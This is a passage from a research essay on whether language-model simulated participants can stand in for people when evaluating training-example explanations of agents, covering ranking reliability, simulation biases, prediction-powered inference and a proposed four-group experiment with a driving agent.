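The overall average correlation was 0.65, which is less impressive than it sounds because three of the studies rank only three conditions. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct one half the time. In the study of decisions with advice, all 14 models had a positive correlation, but nine scored exactly 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. The 14 models probably also share many tendencies, so their results aren't 14 independent confirmations.

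That study comes closest to testing explanations by training example. People decided alone, with a model's advice and highlighted inputs, or with the advice and the two most similar training examples. Only the similar examples improved people's decisions. On data about people's incomes, four of the 14 models reproduced the order of all three conditions found in the human results.

### When a ranking survives

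Simulated participants can be wrong about how well people perform and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues compare them to two thermometers that both read too high but still show which room is warmer. Write h₁ and h₂ for people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ for the simulated participants' errors. The ranking is certain to survive if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|.

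Suppose human designers predict the agent correctly 62 per cent of the time with a level chosen by responsibility and 60 per cent with the most similar level. If simulated designers score 15 points too high with the first and 20 points too high with the second, they reach 77 and 80 per cent, which reverses the order.

Simulated participants may not reliably rank training-history explanations that resemble each other. Kenny and colleagues find that simulated rankings are most reliable when the explanations are clearly different in kind and human performance differs greatly between them. An attributed level and a similar-looking level are both old levels, and the difference in human performance between them may be small. Simulated participants are more likely to be right when comparing an old level with no explanation than when comparing the two levels with each other.

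Running the simulation more often makes a model's ranking more stable but doesn't correct a consistent error. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers per condition reproduced about 93 per cent of the pairwise orderings in a model's full results, and 300 answers reproduced about 97 per cent. Both figures measure only the stability of the model's own ranking.

### Knowing too much, varying too little, agreeing too easily

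Language models are poor at simulating a lack of knowledge. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people, and that simulated pupils and searchers show a "curse of knowledge". If a model can do the task unaided, an explanation can improve its performance only slightly. When Kenny and colleagues repeated the advice study with short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that the researchers left the result out of their main analysis. For the study in which people learned a rule about blood alcohol, they replaced the real data with invented data and meaningless feature names so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of alcohol.

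Super Mario Bros. would need similar treatment, since language models' training data probably includes a great deal about its levels. The data also covers reinforcement learning, so a simulated designer might treat an old level as a record of one training session, while a real designer would take it for the agent's goal. Telling the model to act as a non-expert may not prevent this. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which compared people with synthetic participants in user-experience research, reports that personas, sampling methods and step-by-step reasoning had only superficial effects and did not make the models more humanlike.

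Simulated participants also vary less than people do, according to several comparisons listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). If everyone in a group answers alike, even a small difference between groups can look certain. In the largest replication the paper describes, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects from 156 published studies. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulated study that finds a significant benefit from an old Mario level is therefore weak evidence that designers would benefit.

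Using several models adds variety, but *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that models may agree because they share an error. Some non-expert designers will study the old level carefully and others will barely look at it, so an explanation that helps only careful readers can have a large effect in a simulation but a modest average effect on real people.

The last weakness of simulated users is that they agree with whatever the prompt contains. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users talking to an agent used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39 per cent of their turns, compared with 20 per cent for real users. Prompts that limited politeness reduced some of the gaps between simulated and real users. In Hong and Roth's study, models predicting the robot's next answer tended to repeat its first one, although the explanations usually weakened this tendency.

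A simulated designer that accepts every old level as relevant would make even a random level look useful. Researchers can check for this by also showing random levels. If the simulated designers expect the agent to copy the random level as readily as the attributed one, their answers depend more on the prompt than on the explanation.

Simulated participants should also predict people's answers better than a simple baseline does. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) examines whether they predict a person's survey answers better than a table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. In the level editor, the equivalent baseline would predict that every designer gives the most common human answer, whichever old level she saw.

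### Guessing a system's decision and making one's own

Even a perfect simulation of people in a prediction task might not show whether an explanation helps in practice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments with pictures of food. In the first, 183 people predicted whether a system would judge that a plate contained more than a certain percentage of fat. This is a proxy task, meaning a substitute for the decision the system is meant to support. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the system's advice. The system was a mock-up that was wrong on six of 24 plates.

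Each person who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four plates that the system considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

| | Guessing the system's decision | Making one's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Average trust, similar plates / ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Correct when the system made an error, similar plates / ingredients | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

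People's preference reversed when the task changed. Accuracy in the proxy task did not differ between the two explanations. In real decisions, people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but the similar plates helped them notice the system's errors. Overall accuracy was still about the same with both explanations, because the system was usually right and people then did well with either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

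The researchers suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. Someone who has to guess what the system will do has to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can accept the advice without reading it. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, so in real decisions they may have accepted the system's answer rather than check the list. In a smaller study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made people pay more attention to them.

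Simulated participants are likely to share the limitations of the proxy task. A language model has no reason to save effort and can't get bored halfway through 24 plates. It processes every word about an earlier accident, while a passenger in a moving car may only glance at the screen.

Later studies of real decisions have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a model's advice. They got 72.5 per cent right with explanations written by a language model, compared with 48.5 per cent when they saw only the model's answer. They also rated these explanations most favourably, so ratings matched performance in this study. They corrected 47.5 per cent of the model's errors with these explanations and 27.5 per cent without any.

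*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on advice. Ratings can evidently match performance in one task and contradict it in another.

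### Correcting simulated answers with a few human ones

Simulated answers can still be useful if researchers collect some human answers to the same questions. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses the human answers to measure the simulation's average error and subtract it:

estimate = mean simulated answer + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) on shared items.

A shared item is a question that both a person and the model answer after seeing the same explanation. Suppose researchers want to know how often non-experts correctly predict the level designer's next addition after seeing an old level. The model answers 2,000 questions and gets 70 per cent right. On 60 separate shared items, the model gets 43 right and people get 36. The correction is (36 − 43)/60, or −0.117, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.117 = 0.583.

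The correction doesn't require the simulation to be accurate, but Hullman and colleagues list other conditions. The items that both people and the model answer have to come from the same population as the rest. If people answered only the easy questions, the correction wouldn't fit the harder ones. The model also must not have trained on the answers.

How much the simulated answers add depends on r, the correlation between human and simulated answers to the same item. In this example, human answers have a variance of 0.24 and simulated answers 0.21, which are the values for answers that are right 60 and 70 per cent of the time. The variance of the estimate is

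0.21/2000 + (0.24 + 0.21 − 2r√(0.24 × 0.21))/60.

With r = 0.8, the variance is 0.00162. The average of n human judgements alone has a variance of 0.24/n, so researchers would need about 148 judgements for the same precision. With r = 0.3, the variance is 0.00536, equivalent to only 45 human judgements. The researchers collected 60, so their estimate would have been more precise without the simulation. The simulation improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.48.

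A weight prevents this loss. The weighted version starts from the human average and adjusts it:

estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on shared items − simulated mean on the other items).

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it does not use the simulation. The best weight is about 0.83 for the higher correlation and 0.31 for the lower one.

| Correlation | Value of the data with λ = 1 | Value with the best weight |
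|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 148 human judgements | 158 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 66 |

In practice, researchers have to estimate the weight from their data, so a small sample may not quite achieve these values.

The higher correlation, 0.8, is also very optimistic. If people are right 60 per cent of the time and the simulation 70 per cent, it is practically the highest correlation possible. The simulation would have to correctly answer virtually every question that a person gets right. In Hong and Roth's study, people and the language model agreed on about 60 per cent of predictions. With the accuracies in this example, that agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.13, and even with the best weight, 60 human judgements would be worth only 61.

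Published gains are modest too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another application, with 100 human responses, gained up to 14 per cent. They ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure the simulation's error might be just as happy using those answers alone. That may often be true for a study of explanations with 60 participants.

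Researchers comparing explanations need human answers for each kind of explanation. If simulated designers overestimate human accuracy by 5 points without an old level and by 20 with one, a correction measured only without old levels would make them look 15 points more helpful than they are. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the remaining errors meant that 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) likewise recommends using simulated subjects to amplify human responses, not to replace them.

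The calculation also assumes that the 60 human judgements are independent, so 60 judgements from only six people would be worth less.

### A test with four groups

A single experiment could test both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can use it. It needs an agent whose training can be replayed exactly, such as the driving agent that Irfan and colleagues built, so that engineers can remove experiences and establish which ones changed an action.

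Suppose the car brakes before a bend. In one training drive, it went straight on there and left the road. Without that drive in its training, the car would go straight on now, so the accident is a cause of the braking. In another drive, the car was at almost the same speed and position and went straight on without trouble. Removing that drive doesn't change what the trained car does, although the drive suggests that the car will go straight on.

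The researchers collect a dozen such cases, in which the cause and the most similar example point to different actions. Participants see each situation and predict what the car did. One group also sees the example whose removal changes the action, another sees the nearest neighbour, a third sees a random example and a fourth sees no example. The random example should come from a drive that ended in the same way as the causal one, so that a difference between these groups can't come merely from seeing a crash. All the examples have the same caption, such as "this happened in the car's training", because it would be false to tell people that a random drive caused the action.

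Participants also need some ordinary cases in which both examples point to the same action. Otherwise they might learn to predict the opposite of whatever they see. The researchers score the ordinary cases separately.

| Accuracy in the cases of conflict | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Highest with the cause, lowest with the neighbour | People can use the cause, and resemblance misleads them |
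| Lowest with the neighbour, the other three equal | People rely on resemblance but can't use the cause |
| Lower with the cause than with nothing | People misread the cause, perhaps expecting the car to repeat what it shows |
| Equally high with all three examples, lower with nothing | Seeing an example makes people think harder, but its content doesn't matter |
| Equal in all four groups | People ignore the examples or can't interpret them |
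| Highest with the neighbour | People don't read similar examples in the way the researchers assumed |

If people predict the agent's actions less accurately when they see the cause than when they see no explanation, the explanation is faithful but harmful. The researchers could then look at the wrong answers. If most people who saw the accident predicted that the car would go straight on, they took the accident as an example of what the car would do again, and a caption saying that the car lost points for crashing might help.

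With 40 people in each group and 12 cases per person, the study would detect a difference of about 11 percentage points 80% of the time, assuming that people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. People could also predict each action twice, before and after they see the example. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach and found that its written explanations significantly improved predictions of an agent's next action. The group without examples would also have to predict each action twice, since a second look may help by itself.

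The same cases can test an attribution method. One group would see the example that the method ranks highest instead of the known cause. The share of these examples whose removal changes the action measures the method's faithfulness, and the difference in accuracy between this group and the group that sees nothing measures its usefulness. If this group did better even though the method rarely ranked the true cause first, the researchers would look for what else in the examples had helped.

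Simulated participants could try the cases first. If they predict an action correctly without seeing any example, the case may be too easy. A few people should check this, because the model simulating the participants may have more knowledge of driving than they do.

Because the researchers choose cases in which the cause points to the right answer, a good score shows that people can read a causal example, but not how often they would need one. The researchers should therefore also count how often the cause and the nearest neighbour (the most similar drive) point to different actions in ordinary driving. If they differ in 2 out of 100 decisions, a passenger who only wants to predict the car would lose little by seeing the nearest neighbour instead, and the developer could skip finding the cause. If they differ in 30, passengers who see the nearest neighbour would regularly learn to expect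 the wrong action.
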